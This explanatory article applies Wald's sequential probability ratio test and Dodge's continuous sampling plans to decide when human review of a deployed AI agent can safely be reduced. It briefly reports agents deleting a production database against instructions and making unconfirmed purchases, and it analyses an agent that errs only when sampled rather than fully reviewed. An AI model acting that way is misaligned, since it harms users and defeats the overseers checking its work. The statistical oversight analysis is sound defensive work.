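# Sequential testing and reliability demonstration for reducing human review of deployed AI agents

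## The decision to review an agent less

Sequential testing and reliability demonstration are two families of statistical methods for judging, from a growing record of trials, whether something fails rarely enough to trust. A sequential test evaluates the evidence after every observation and stops once there is enough to decide. A reliability demonstration plan sets in advance how much testing is required and how many failures are allowed. Statisticians and engineers developed both in the mid-twentieth century for factory output and hardware. Organisations that have people check an AI agent's work now face the same problem. They build up a record of how often reviewers had to step in, and eventually someone proposes checking less. These methods help determine whether the record supports doing so.

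There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), most agents have some capacity to plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents run on a large language model that calls tools, which are programs that let it read files, change a database, send a message or make a payment. A customer-support agent might look up an order, draft a reply and issue a refund. Its reviewers look at what it proposes or has done and either let it stand or intervene, which means rejecting it, correcting it or taking over the task.

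### Levels of review

Organisations can arrange this checking in several ways, which differ in how much work they demand and in what they leave on record.

| Level of review | What people check | What the record covers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Every action, before it takes effect | All of the agent's work |
| Review afterwards | Every action, once it has taken effect | All of the agent's work, but errors have already done their damage |
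| Checks on a random sample | A share of actions picked by chance | A representative fraction of the work |
| Exceptions only | Actions that a rule, a monitoring program or the agent itself flags | Flagged cases; an error that raised no flag leaves no trace |

Here, "loosening" means moving an agent down this table, which doesn't require any change to the agent itself. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. They describe five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. IMDA draws on their work for its four levels, which run from a person approving every action to a person only observing and possibly auditing the work later.

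Real deployments mix the levels, usually by type of action. The scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) lets its agents freely read data and edit files inside the user's own directories, but a person must approve every workflow an agent submits for execution. Two of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combine sampling with exceptions. A language model scores its confidence in each output, experts see the low-scoring ones, and the team samples some of the rest at random.

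The amount of human review also varies widely. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems between July and October 2025 and found that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. That figure describes one year's practice among respondents who came largely from the researchers' own networks. At the other extreme, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, using company disclosures, that staff at the companies building the most advanced models review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them.

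### Why organisations loosen review, and how they decide

The most obvious reason to review an agent less is to save time. Among the practitioners surveyed by Pan and colleagues, 80% gave higher productivity as a reason for deploying agents and 72% gave fewer hours of human work. Having a person check every action reduces both gains. Agents also stand idle while they wait for review. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that sessions with Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Adding agents increases the amount of work to review, but, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, human judgement does not grow with the number of code changes that agents can produce. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

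The other motive is fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tire of the prompts and switch to a mode with no restrictions. Both companies published these findings while introducing an automated reviewer to replace the human one, so they have a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human approval. Outside the two companies, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds per-action oversight under strain, and notes several sources that favour graduated autonomy, in which operators match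 the form of oversight to the length and stakes of the task.

Much of the reduction in review happens without anyone deciding on it. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the program to stop prompting them about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an Anthropic study that new users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Users may well be learning something real about the agent over that time, but when they reduce review out of habit, they have no way to tell this from automation bias, which MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, defines in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance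 Framework for Agentic AI* as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past.

The deliberate procedures that organisations do describe tend to use measurements but not formal statistical methods. GitLab, which sells tools for software development, has published guidance under which an agent first suggests actions, then acts with approval, and finally runs alone while people handle exceptions. Before each step up, a team should track how often people accept the agent's output, how often the agent hands work back, and whether the same kind of stop keeps recurring. The team should also set an explicit threshold for accuracy or success rate "over enough instances".

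This advice is sound but incomplete. GitLab does not say how many instances are enough, how likely a poor agent is to pass by luck, or whether a team may check the running total every morning and promote the agent the first day it meets the threshold. Two teams could both follow the guidance with a 99% threshold but take very different risks if one promoted its agent after 20 actions and the other after 2,000.

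### Intervention rate and unit of exposure

The natural summary of a review record is the intervention rate, the number of interventions divided by the amount of reviewed work. Similar measures already exist under other names. IMDA recommends tracking the "human override rate", which is how often people reject or modify an agent's actions. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which proposes promoting agents skill by skill, divides the number of corrected outputs by the number of outputs in a window.

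The denominator, or unit of exposure, needs as much care as the numerator. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate their system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can touch, and went ahead without review. The automated reviewer examined the other 720 and refused 7. Seven refusals are about 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions, a fourteenfold difference from the same events. For the purpose of judging the agent only the first figure is an intervention rate, since nobody examined the 9,280 sandboxed actions and their contribution of zero refusals says nothing about how many were wrong. (The reviewer here was itself a program, but the arithmetic would be the same for a person.)

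The rate also depends on the size of the unit. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans, so a claim that they reject its proposals "3% of the time" would mislead a reader thinking of plans. Even for one kind of work, the error rate depends on whether we count actions or conversations. If a support conversation has five actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in the conversation is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. At 3% per action, it is 14.1%. From here on, the unit is a single action unless stated otherwise.

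An observed rate can also differ from the true rate, which is the long-run proportion of actions that would need intervention if the agent continued under the same conditions. If reviewers check ten actions and intervene in none, the observed rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and actions are independent, the chance of ten clean actions in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance is 90% when the true rate is 1% and 74% when it is 3%, so a clean run of ten does little to distinguish between those rates. Even an agent that needs intervention in one action out of ten would produce such a run 35% of the time.

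An agent with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)¹⁰ chance of getting ten clean approvals in a row. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 25.9%. Taneja and Weber (2026) use this result in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* to argue against what they call the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because at 95% confidence those approvals cannot rule out an agent that gets a quarter of its actions wrong.

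### Two errors and the burden of proof

Because an agent's true rate is unknown, any rule for loosening review will sometimes make one of two errors. Wrongful loosening means reducing review of an agent whose true rate is unacceptable, and needless review means keeping full review of an agent whose true rate is acceptable. The largest probability of wrongful loosening that an organisation permits is α, and the largest probability of needless review it permits is β. (Hardware handbooks call the risk of wrongful loosening consumer's risk and label it β, and call the risk of needless review producer's risk and label it α.) For a given amount of evidence, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common, so lowering both requires more evidence.

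A test starts from a presumption that stands until the data overturn it, and here the presumption should be that the agent is unacceptable. Suppose that an intervention rate of 1% is acceptable and 3% is not, and that an organisation instead presumes the agent acceptable, withdrawing that presumption only on evidence that an agent at 1% would produce less than 5% of the time. After ten actions, one intervention is not enough, because an agent at 1% has a 9.6% chance of at least one, so the organisation would need to see two. An agent at 3% has a 97% chance of fewer than two interventions in ten actions, so it would nearly always pass. The fewer actions the organisation reviews, the more easily a bad agent passes. If the agent is presumed unacceptable, a short record does not change the amount of review.

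The two errors also have different consequences. Needless review takes staff time and causes delay, but each checked action adds evidence that tends to correct the mistake. When review is wrongly reduced, the agent's errors reach customers and become harder to detect, because reviewers who check one action in ten need about ten times as long to see the same number of errors. Some errors cannot be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions and how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the required confirmation, although internal assessments had judged both agents capable.

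*PegasusAI Studio* also places the burden of proof on those who want less review, since its developers want evidence that the agent performs a class of action reliably without human correction before those actions may run unattended. GitLab starts from a similar position but reverses the burden once a step has cleared the threshold. From then on, the team should regularly review why autonomy has not widened. That reversal is reasonable if a bad agent would have had difficulty clearing the threshold, but if the threshold was ten clean actions, the team would be presuming in favor of an agent it still knows very little about.

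β still matters, because an organisation that demands near-certainty before it relaxes any review will tire its reviewers and tempt its staff to switch the checks off. It then still pays for review but gets little of the protection.

### The running example and its assumptions

An invented case will carry the comparison of methods. A retailer runs a customer-support agent that answers questions, updates accounts and issues refunds, and a reviewer approves every action before it takes effect. The company is considering a move to checks on a random sample. It has settled on these figures:

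- acceptable intervention rate: 1% of actions
- unacceptable intervention rate: 3% of actions
- permitted probability of wrongful loosening, α: 5%
- permitted probability of needless review, β: 10%

The setting is demanding. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores agents on benchmark tasks that include customer service, and treats reliability as a precondition for automating such work. It reports that wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation. The example nevertheless counts every intervention equally, whether the reviewer stopped a wrong refund or rewrote a clumsy sentence. A real company might well set separate limits for refunds.

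The simple methods make three assumptions. The first is that actions are independent, so one error does not make another more or less likely. An agent that has misread the refund policy violates this assumption, because it will make the same mistake with every customer the policy affects. Such correlated failures increase the amount of evidence needed, often by a great deal. The second assumption is that the true failure rate stays constant throughout the record, but a new product line or a new version of the underlying model can change it overnight. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that they keep old models running because newer ones break their agents' workflows. The third is that reviewers catch every error and reject no correct actions, which would make the intervention rate equal to the failure rate, but real reviewers miss some errors.

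Under these assumptions, the company's four figures set the requirements for any method. If the agent's true error rate is 3% or higher, the probability that the rule loosens review must be at most 5%. If the true rate is 1% or lower, that probability must be at least 90%. The figures set no requirement for rates in between, such as 2%, where the company has agreed in advance to accept either decision. Narrowing this gap would require a longer record.

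## Wald's sequential test, 1943 to 1948

The retailer could fix a number of actions in advance, count the interventions among them, and loosen review if there were few enough. This was the standard way to design a statistical test until the 1940s, but it wastes effort because reviewers have to finish the planned sample even when the answer is obvious early. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which removes that waste, came out of a wartime complaint about ammunition trials.

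### A Navy captain's objection

In the summer of 1942 Warren Weaver, who organised mathematical research for the American war effort, asked the Columbia statistician Harold Hotelling to help him recruit a team. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, Hotelling referred him to two former students, Allen Wallis and Jacob Wolfowitz, who formed the core of a new Statistical Research Group at Columbia. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), which draws on Wallis's memoir, lists Milton Friedman, Leonard Savage and Abraham Wald among the group's other members.

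One of the group's problems was how to compare two projectile designs. The Navy fired them in pairs and recorded which did better each time. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces Friedman's account of the standard advice, which was to fire a set number of pairs, perhaps 1,000, and call a design superior if it won more than, say, 53% of them. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this could be wasteful, because an experienced ordnance officer watching the trial would often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better, and would stop.

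Schuyler was right about the waste, but if an officer stops a test when he feels sure, its error rate is unknown. Friedman and Wallis looked for a rule that would stop early and still control the risk of a wrong answer. They did not fully solve the problem and took it to Wald, who set out a general theory in a restricted report in September 1943.

Wald made the theory public in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), which the government also issued as a research report marked "No longer restricted". His companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), presents the method as a way to choose between two actions. For the retailer, these are loosening review and keeping it as it is.

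### The likelihood ratio and its two boundaries

The test compares two specific claims about the agent: that its true intervention rate is 1%, and that it is 3%. After each action it asks how much more probable the whole record would be under the first claim than under the second. That number is the likelihood ratio. If reviewers have checked *n* actions and intervened in *k* of them, it is

L = (0.01ᵏ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ) / (0.03ᵏ × 0.97ⁿ⁻ᵏ).

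The ratio starts at 1. Each clean action multiplies it by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, because clean actions are only slightly more common from the better agent. Each intervention multiplies it by 0.01/0.03, or one third, because interventions are three times as common from the worse agent. One intervention therefore changes the ratio much more than one clean action does.

Wald's rule uses an upper boundary *A* and a lower boundary *B*. If the ratio rises to *A*, the company loosens review. If it falls to *B*, the company keeps full review. Otherwise, the reviewers check another action. Wald showed that such a test is certain to end if the observations are independent.

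The boundaries control the errors for a simple reason. Take any record that brings the ratio up to *A*. By construction, an agent at 1% is at least *A* times as likely to produce that record as an agent at 3%. Adding up all such records gives

P(loosen, if the rate is 1%) ≥ *A* × P(loosen, if the rate is 3%).

The left side is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Therefore an agent at 3% has at most a 1/*A* chance of ever getting its review loosened. The argument already covers every moment at which the test might stop, so checking after each action does no harm. (Later statisticians built e-processes on the same property.) The same reasoning at the lower boundary gives

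P(keep, if the rate is 1%) ≤ *B* × P(keep, if the rate is 3%).

To choose the boundaries, Wald treated both inequalities as equalities and put in the permitted risks. That gives *A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 10%, *A* is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and *B* is 0.10/0.95, about 0.105.

This last step is an approximation, because the ratio usually jumps a little past a boundary instead of landing exactly on it. The inequalities still hold, so with these boundaries the probability of wrongful loosening is at most 1/18, or 5.6%, and that of needless review is at most 10.5%. Their sum is at most the intended 15%, so they cannot both exceed their targets.

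The real error rates are often well below target. QuantEcon ran 20,000 simulated tests with the same targets, α = 5% and β = 10%, on a problem where single observations were very informative, and found error rates of 1.2% and 2.2%. When it moved the two hypotheses closer together, the rates rose to 3.3% and 7.0%, still below target. On this harder problem, the loosest boundaries it tried cut the average test from 11.1 observations to 2.2 but raised the error rates to 14.6% and 41%.

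### The support agent under the test

Logarithms turn the multiplication into a running score that starts at zero. Each clean action adds ln(0.99/0.97), about 0.0204, and each intervention subtracts ln 3, about 1.099. The company loosens review when the score reaches ln 18, about 2.89, and keeps full review when it falls to ln 0.105, about −2.25.

An agent with a perfect record therefore passes after 142 actions, since 2.89 divided by 0.0204 is 141.6. Each intervention delays passing by about 55 actions, counting the failed action itself and the 54 clean ones needed to recover the lost score. Reviewers don't need to calculate anything, because the company can print the whole test in advance.

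| Interventions so far | Loosen review at action | Keep full review if the latest intervention came by action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 142 | – |
| 1 | 197 | – |
| 2 | 252 | – |
| 3 | 307 | 54 |
| 4 | 361 | 109 |
| 5 | 416 | 163 |
| 6 | 471 | 218 |

Two interventions cannot end the test, even if they come on the agent's first two actions, because they lower the score by only 2.20. A third ends it if it comes within the first 54 actions; otherwise, the reviewers continue.

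On a graph of interventions against actions, the boundaries are two parallel lines that rise by 1.82 interventions per hundred actions. An agent's score stays level on average if its true intervention rate is 1.82%, tends to rise if the rate is lower, and tends to fall if it is higher. Engineers later used the same type of boundaries for sequential life tests of hardware, with operating hours in place of actions.

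### How long it takes

Nobody can know in advance how many actions a sequential test will need, but Wald found a way to estimate the average. It equals the average final score divided by the average change in score per action. For an agent at 1%, the average change is 0.99 × 0.0204 − 0.01 × 1.099, or about 0.0092. If the score ends at 2.89 with probability 90% and at −2.25 with probability 10%, its average final value is 2.38, so the test takes about 258 actions on average. For an agent at 3%, the average change is −0.0132 and the average final score is −1.99, which gives about 152 actions.

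These estimates assume that the score stops exactly on a boundary. This is nearly true at the top, where the score rises in steps of 0.02, but at the bottom an intervention subtracts 1.1 at once and usually carries the score well past −2.25. A score that low is less likely to occur by chance than the formula assumes, so tests run longer and needless review is rarer. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths through the table gives averages of about 274 actions at 1% and 180 at 3%. The probability of needless review is 6.9% instead of 10%, and that of wrongful loosening is 5.1%, slightly over the company's limit. If 5% is a hard limit, the company can guarantee it by raising the upper boundary from 18 to 20. An agent with a perfect record would then need 147 clean actions instead of 142.

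The smallest fixed-size test that meets the company's requirements reviews 436 actions and loosens review if there are at most 7 interventions. The next table compares it with the sequential test at several true rates. A test's operating characteristic is the chance of loosening review as a function of the true rate.

| True intervention rate | Chance of loosening, SPRT | Chance of loosening, 436 actions | Average actions reviewed, SPRT |
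|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 194 |
| 1% | 93% | 93% | 274 |
| 2% | 36% | 36% | 323 |
| 3% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 180 |
| 5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 76 |

The two tests make nearly the same decisions, so the saving in review doesn't come from accepting more risk. For an agent with a 1% intervention rate, the SPRT needs 37% fewer actions on average, and at 3% it needs 59% fewer. The 59% slightly overstates the SPRT's advantage, because reviewers using the fixed plan could stop at the eighth intervention, when the agent has already failed. At a 3% intervention rate, that would happen after about 264 actions on average. Stopping early would save almost no review for a good agent, because the fixed plan cannot pass it until close to the end.

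Deciding to loosen review after 142 actions instead of 436 saves the retailer's reviewers time immediately. An early decision to keep full review saves them no time, because they go on checking every action, but it gives the retailer an earlier warning that the agent needs work.

### The optimality theorem and its limits

Wald had conjectured that no other test could do better on average, and Wald and Wolfowitz proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948). If a rival test's two error probabilities are no larger than those of an SPRT between two simple hypotheses, the rival needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The result is unusually strong because it means such a rival can't finish sooner on average for good agents even by taking longer for bad ones, or the reverse.

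Wald's estimates also give the minimum average length of any test. Each observation supplies only a limited amount of evidence on average, and a decision with error risks of 5% and 10% requires a certain total. For the retailer, any test with those risks that uses only the sequence of clean actions and interventions must average at least 258 actions if the true rate is 1% and 152 if it is 3%. A company that wants a faster decision has to accept larger risks, set its two rates further apart, or record something more informative than whether a reviewer stepped in.

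The theorem covers only the two rates named in the hypotheses. A real agent's rate may well fall between them, where the test takes longest. At 2%, the retailer's test averages 323 actions, still fewer than the fixed-size test's 436, but this advantage depends on the risks chosen. If the company lowered both risks to 0.1%, the SPRT would need more than 2,100 actions on average for an agent near 1.8%, while a fixed-size test would need roughly 1,800. The company has said that either decision would be acceptable for such an agent.

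Some tests also last much longer than average. About one in eight lasts beyond 436 actions when the true rate is 1%, and nearly one in four does when it is 2%. The test has no maximum length, so a manager planning reviewers' shifts will want a cap. The safe way to apply one is to keep full review if the test reaches the cap undecided. This cannot increase the probability of wrongly loosening review, but it does increase needless review. With a cap of 436 actions, about 19% of agents whose true rate is 1% would stay under full review, nearly twice what the company permits. A cap of 700 lowers this to about 9%.

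Wald's guarantee covers only one test. If the retailer keeps full review, changes nothing about the agent, and starts again from zero, an agent at 3% has about a 5% chance of passing each time and a 41% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Starting the count just after the most recent intervention also gives the agent extra attempts, because it discards the evidence against the agent and keeps the clean run that follows. The company should fix the starting point before it sees the record and require a real change to the agent before allowing a new test.

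The intervention rate observed when a test stops is also a poor estimate of the true rate. The test reduces review as soon as an agent's record looks good enough, and some records look good partly by chance, so the observed rates of passing agents are too low on average. Among agents with a true rate of 1% that pass the retailer's test, the observed rate averages about 0.67%. Among passing agents with a true rate of 2%, it averages about 0.9%, less than half the true rate.

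Among agents that pass, those with a true rate of 3% have the same average observed rate as those with a true rate of 1%, about 0.67%. This is because the test always passes an agent at nearly the same likelihood ratio, so records that reach the upper boundary look alike whichever kind of agent produced them. After passing an agent, the company can say that its procedure would rarely have passed a bad one, but it can't treat the observed rate as an estimate of the agent's true rate. For a usable estimate, it needs either a calculation that accounts for the stopping rule or a fresh sample of actions whose size it fixed beforehand.

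### An application to AI agents

The SPRT has recently appeared in software for testing AI agents. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses it for regression testing, which checks whether a change to an agent's instructions, tools or underlying model has made it worse. Each trial is a complete run of the agent on a test task, which a program or another model marks as a pass or a fail. A complex run can cost several dollars, so stopping early can save money.

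His worked example tests whether an agent still passes 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%, with α at 5% and β at 10%. He gives expected sizes of 52 trials if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse, but Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases. The paper gives 109 trials for the fixed-size test, although its own equation gives 190. That equation is better suited to comparing two samples, and the usual approximation for testing one agent against a set standard gives about 101. The SPRT therefore saves roughly half the trials here, and the claimed 69% saving when the agent has got worse is too high.

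Bhardwaj's two risks also differ in meaning from those in the retailer's test. He presumes that the agent is fine until the data show otherwise, so his 5% limits false alarms and his 10% is the chance of passing an agent that has got worse. Those settings may be sensible for a quick check after every software change, with other safeguards behind it. But a company that copied them to decide whether to reduce human review would allow the more dangerous error twice as often as the less dangerous one.

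In Bhardwaj's experiments, the SPRT stopped after an average of 22 trials, compared with 100 for a fixed-size test, and he reports this as a 78% saving "at equivalent error guarantees". Every agent passed every trial, so the test stopped at trial 22 every time, just as the retailer's test always stops at action 142 when the record is perfect. This reduction holds for agents that never fail, but no agent's pass rate dropped during the experiments, so they cannot show how reliably the SPRT would detect a drop. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

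For routine use, he recommends stopping at 30 trials when testing for a drop of at least 15 percentage points. Starting from a 90% pass rate, such a test averages about 28 trials by Wald's formula, so the cap will leave many tests undecided. His procedure sends undecided cases to a person, which is the right default. However, a team that expects the software to settle most cases may have to do more manual checks than it planned.

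Bhardwaj also proposes a "warm start", in which a new version of an agent begins with a score based on its predecessor's results. This would appeal to the retailer, whose agent will change whenever its supplier updates the model, but it is risky. He calculates that, in the worst case, a misleading head start raises a 5% error risk to 37%. In the retailer's test, suppose a new version inherits a score of 2 from a good predecessor but is itself at 3%. It needs only 0.89 more to pass, which takes 44 clean actions, and the guaranteed limit on wrongful loosening rises from 5.6% to 41%. The new version should start from zero unless the company has evidence that the two versions behave alike.

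## Factory rules for inspecting less, 1943 to 1963

Wald's test ends in a single decision, so if the retailer loosens review and the agent later gets worse, the test has no step for restoring review. Factory inspectors used a different kind of rule, which switched them between checking every item and checking a sample for as long as production ran. Harold Dodge, of the Bell Telephone system, published the first such rule for a continuous flow of goods in 1943, the year of Wald's restricted report.

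Dodge and his colleague Harry Romig had already devised a scheme for goods that arrive in lots, or batches. An inspector checks a random sample from each lot and passes the lot if the sample is good enough. Otherwise he checks every item and replaces the defective ones. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, points out that inspectors often want to sample goods in sequence as they are made, which this scheme does not allow. Western Electric's handbook recommends continuous plans for conveyors and other operations where nobody wants to collect goods into lots. A support agent's actions also arrive one at a time.

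### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out Dodge's plan, now called CSP-1, in two steps:

1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of the items. At the first defective one, go back to step 1.

Suppose the retailer sets *i* at 99 and *f* at 10%. An agent with a 3% error rate has a 4.9% chance of completing any given 99 actions without an error. An agent with a perfect record moves to sampling after 99 actions, compared with 142 under Wald's test. An error on the sixtieth action resets the count to zero.

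Inspectors must choose the sample without bias. Hryniewicz lists three acceptable methods: inspecting each item with probability *f*, inspecting every *n*th item, or inspecting one item picked at random from each block of *n*. The second method is risky for the retailer. If every conversation has five actions and reviewers check every tenth action, they will always see the same step, and they will never see a refund if refunds happen at a different step. The calculations below use the first method.

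### How much reviewers check, and what escapes

As before, *p* is the agent's true error rate, so *q* = 1 − *p* is the chance that an action is good. Each cycle of the plan has a period of full review and a period of sampling.

During full review, each attempt at a clean run succeeds with probability *q*ⁱ, so reviewers see (1 − *q*ⁱ)/*q*ⁱ errors on average before an attempt succeeds. Errors come once every 1/*p* actions, which means that full review lasts on average

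u = (1 − qⁱ) / (p qⁱ) actions.

During sampling, reviewers check a fraction *f* of the actions and therefore find an error once every

v = 1 / (f p) actions.

They check all *u* actions in the first period and *fv* of those in the second. The long-run share of actions they check is

F = (u + f v) / (u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f) qⁱ).

If they correct every error they find, the remaining errors make up *p*(1 − *F*) of all actions. Quality engineers call this share the average outgoing quality.

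| True error rate | Average length of full review | Average length of sampling | Share of actions checked | Escaped errors, as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 129 actions | 2,000 actions | 15% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 170 | 1,000 | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 319 | 500 | 45% | 1.10% |
| 3% | 647 | 333 | 69% | 0.92% |
| 5% | 3,189 | 200 | 95% | 0.27% |

The last column rises and then falls. Reviewers who check one action in ten catch one error in ten, so on average nine errors get through before they catch one and restore full review. That average is the same for every agent in the table, but the length of a full cycle of review and sampling varies. A better agent stays in sampling for longer, and a worse one takes longer to get out of full review. The cycle is shortest, at about 818 actions, when the true error rate is about 2.1%. Nine errors in 818 actions is 1.1%, the largest share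 that gets through at any constant error rate. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL).

### What the limit guarantees

Dodge's plan would not meet the retailer's requirements as a test of the agent. The retailer wants an agent with a 3% error rate to have at most a 5% chance of getting its review loosened. Under Dodge's plan, such an agent is certain to reach sampling eventually, and to keep returning to it, because each error only restarts the count. The plan restarts the count by design, although doing so in Wald's test would be cheating.

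This is acceptable because the plan limits the errors that get through without deciding whether the agent is good. Suppose the retailer uses Wald's test once, passes an agent with a 3% error rate by bad luck, and then checks 10% of its actions indefinitely. Errors escape in 2.7% of actions. Under Dodge's plan, the same agent lets through 0.92%, because reviewers check more of its actions after they find errors. For an agent with a 1% error rate, the plan only reduces escaped errors from 0.90% to 0.77% of actions, and the retailer has to check 23% of actions instead of 10%.

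The plan never passes or fails an agent, but a company can learn something about its agent from the review workload. If reviewers are checking two of every three actions month after month, the agent's error rate is probably above 1%.

The limit depends on *i* and *f*. Some recent proposals for AI agents also count consecutive approvals, and Taneja and Weber criticised the common figure of ten. With *i* at 10 and *f* at 10%, the limit is about 10% of all actions. The retailer could keep its 1.1% limit and sample only one action in a hundred if it raised the required clean run from 99 to 237. For an agent with a 1% error rate, reviewers would then check 10% of actions overall instead of 23%. This seems better as long as the agent's error rate stays constant.

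### If the agent gets worse just after review loosens

Dodge calculated his limit for a process in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman's *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* defines statistical control as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. The retailer's example makes the same two assumptions.

Suppose the retailer's agent completes its 99 clean actions, and then its error rate jumps on the first day of sampling. On average, nine errors escape before reviewers catch one, whatever the new rate is. At a 3% error rate, that takes about 333 actions, and at 30%, about 33. During that stretch, errors escape in 2.7% of actions in the first case and 27% in the second, both well above the supposed limit of 1.1%. About one time in twenty, at least 28 errors escape before reviewers catch one.

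Dodge knew of this danger and, Hryniewicz reports, chose *f* to limit the chance that inspectors would miss a sudden jump in the defect rate to *p* for *N* items in a row, which is (1 − *f p*)ᴺ. If the retailer sampled one action in ten and the defect rate jumped to 3%, about 1,000 actions would pass before this chance fell to 5%.

Lowering *f* from 10% to 1% keeps the same long-run limit but raises the average number of errors that escape after a jump, (1 − *f*)/*f*, from 9 to 99. Girshick notes that in a related family of plans, the sampling rate has little effect on average quality but a large effect on how much quality varies. A company that cares about bad weeks as well as the yearly average should therefore choose the sampling rate first and the length of the clean run second.

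A single jump costs the retailer a burst of errors, but if the agent then stays at its new rate, the long-run average returns to 1.1% or less. Repeated changes that coincide with changes in review do lasting damage. The worst case is an agent that makes no errors under full review and nothing but errors under sampling. Each cycle then consists of 99 good actions and, on average, ten bad ones, of which reviewers catch the last. Nine escaped errors in 109 actions is 8.3%, more than seven times Dodge's limit. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, though a different one from Dodge's, and the general formula is

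(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i).

Hryniewicz notes that critics find these conditions hardly realistic, since they imply an "evil demon" who knows the inspector's every move. A milder version of the problem can occur without an adversary. If the retailer gives its agent a new type of refund to handle just as it relaxes review, the clean run that justified relaxing review came from different work, so it is safer to make the two changes at separate times.

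### Plans that hold without a stable process

Wald and Wolfowitz proposed a remedy in 1945, a family of plans whose average limit holds no matter how the process behaves. Girshick describes a version that the US Census Bureau was using in 1948 to control errors in coding and punch-card work. This clerical work was closer to a support agent's work than shell production was.

Inspectors divide the work into blocks of *k* items and check one item at random from each block. When they have found *m* errors, they count the blocks they have sampled. If the count is at least *N*, they continue sampling. If it is a smaller number *n*, they check every item in the next *N* − *n* blocks and then begin again.

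For the retailer, *k* = 10, *m* = 3 and *N* = 245 give almost the same limit as before. On average, nine errors get through for each one found in the sample, so three found errors mean about 27 escaped ones. The plan spreads these over at least 245 blocks, or 2,450 actions, so about 1.1% of actions are escaped errors. The calculation doesn't use the agent's error rate, so that rate need not be constant.

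If an agent began getting every action wrong, reviewers would find three errors in the first three blocks, miss 27 others, and then review all of the next 2,420 actions. The long-run average would stay within the limit, but the 27 missed errors are three times the nine expected under Dodge's plan. Girshick acknowledges this weakness. He quotes Wald and Wolfowitz's claim that even Maxwell's demon, the imaginary creature in physics that sorts molecules one at a time, could not push the average above the limit. But he adds that the demon could bunch the defects so badly that the long-run guarantee would lose much of its value. The plan also begins with sampling, before anyone has evidence about the process. For a new agent, the retailer would do better to require a period of full review first.

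### Rules that forgive an error or loosen further

Dodge's plan returns to full inspection after a single error, which Hryniewicz calls its weakest point because frequent switching is hard to organise. Even with an agent that makes errors in only 1% of its actions, the retailer's reviewers would return to full review after about 1,000 actions under sampling, and a manager can't easily find extra reviewers at a day's notice.

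In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey published a more tolerant version, CSP-2. When inspectors find a defective item during sampling, they keep sampling and return to full inspection only if they find another within the next *k* sampled items. With *k* also at 99, an agent with a 1% error rate would stay in sampling for an average of about 2,590 actions instead of 1,000, and one with a 3% error rate for about 680 instead of 333. The limit on escaped errors would rise from 1.1% to about 1.5%. Because CSP-2 gives little protection against a sudden collapse in quality, Dodge and Torrey also proposed CSP-3, under which inspectors who find a defect check the next four items in a row and restore full inspection immediately if any is bad. This adds four checks and suits an agent whose mistakes come in clusters.

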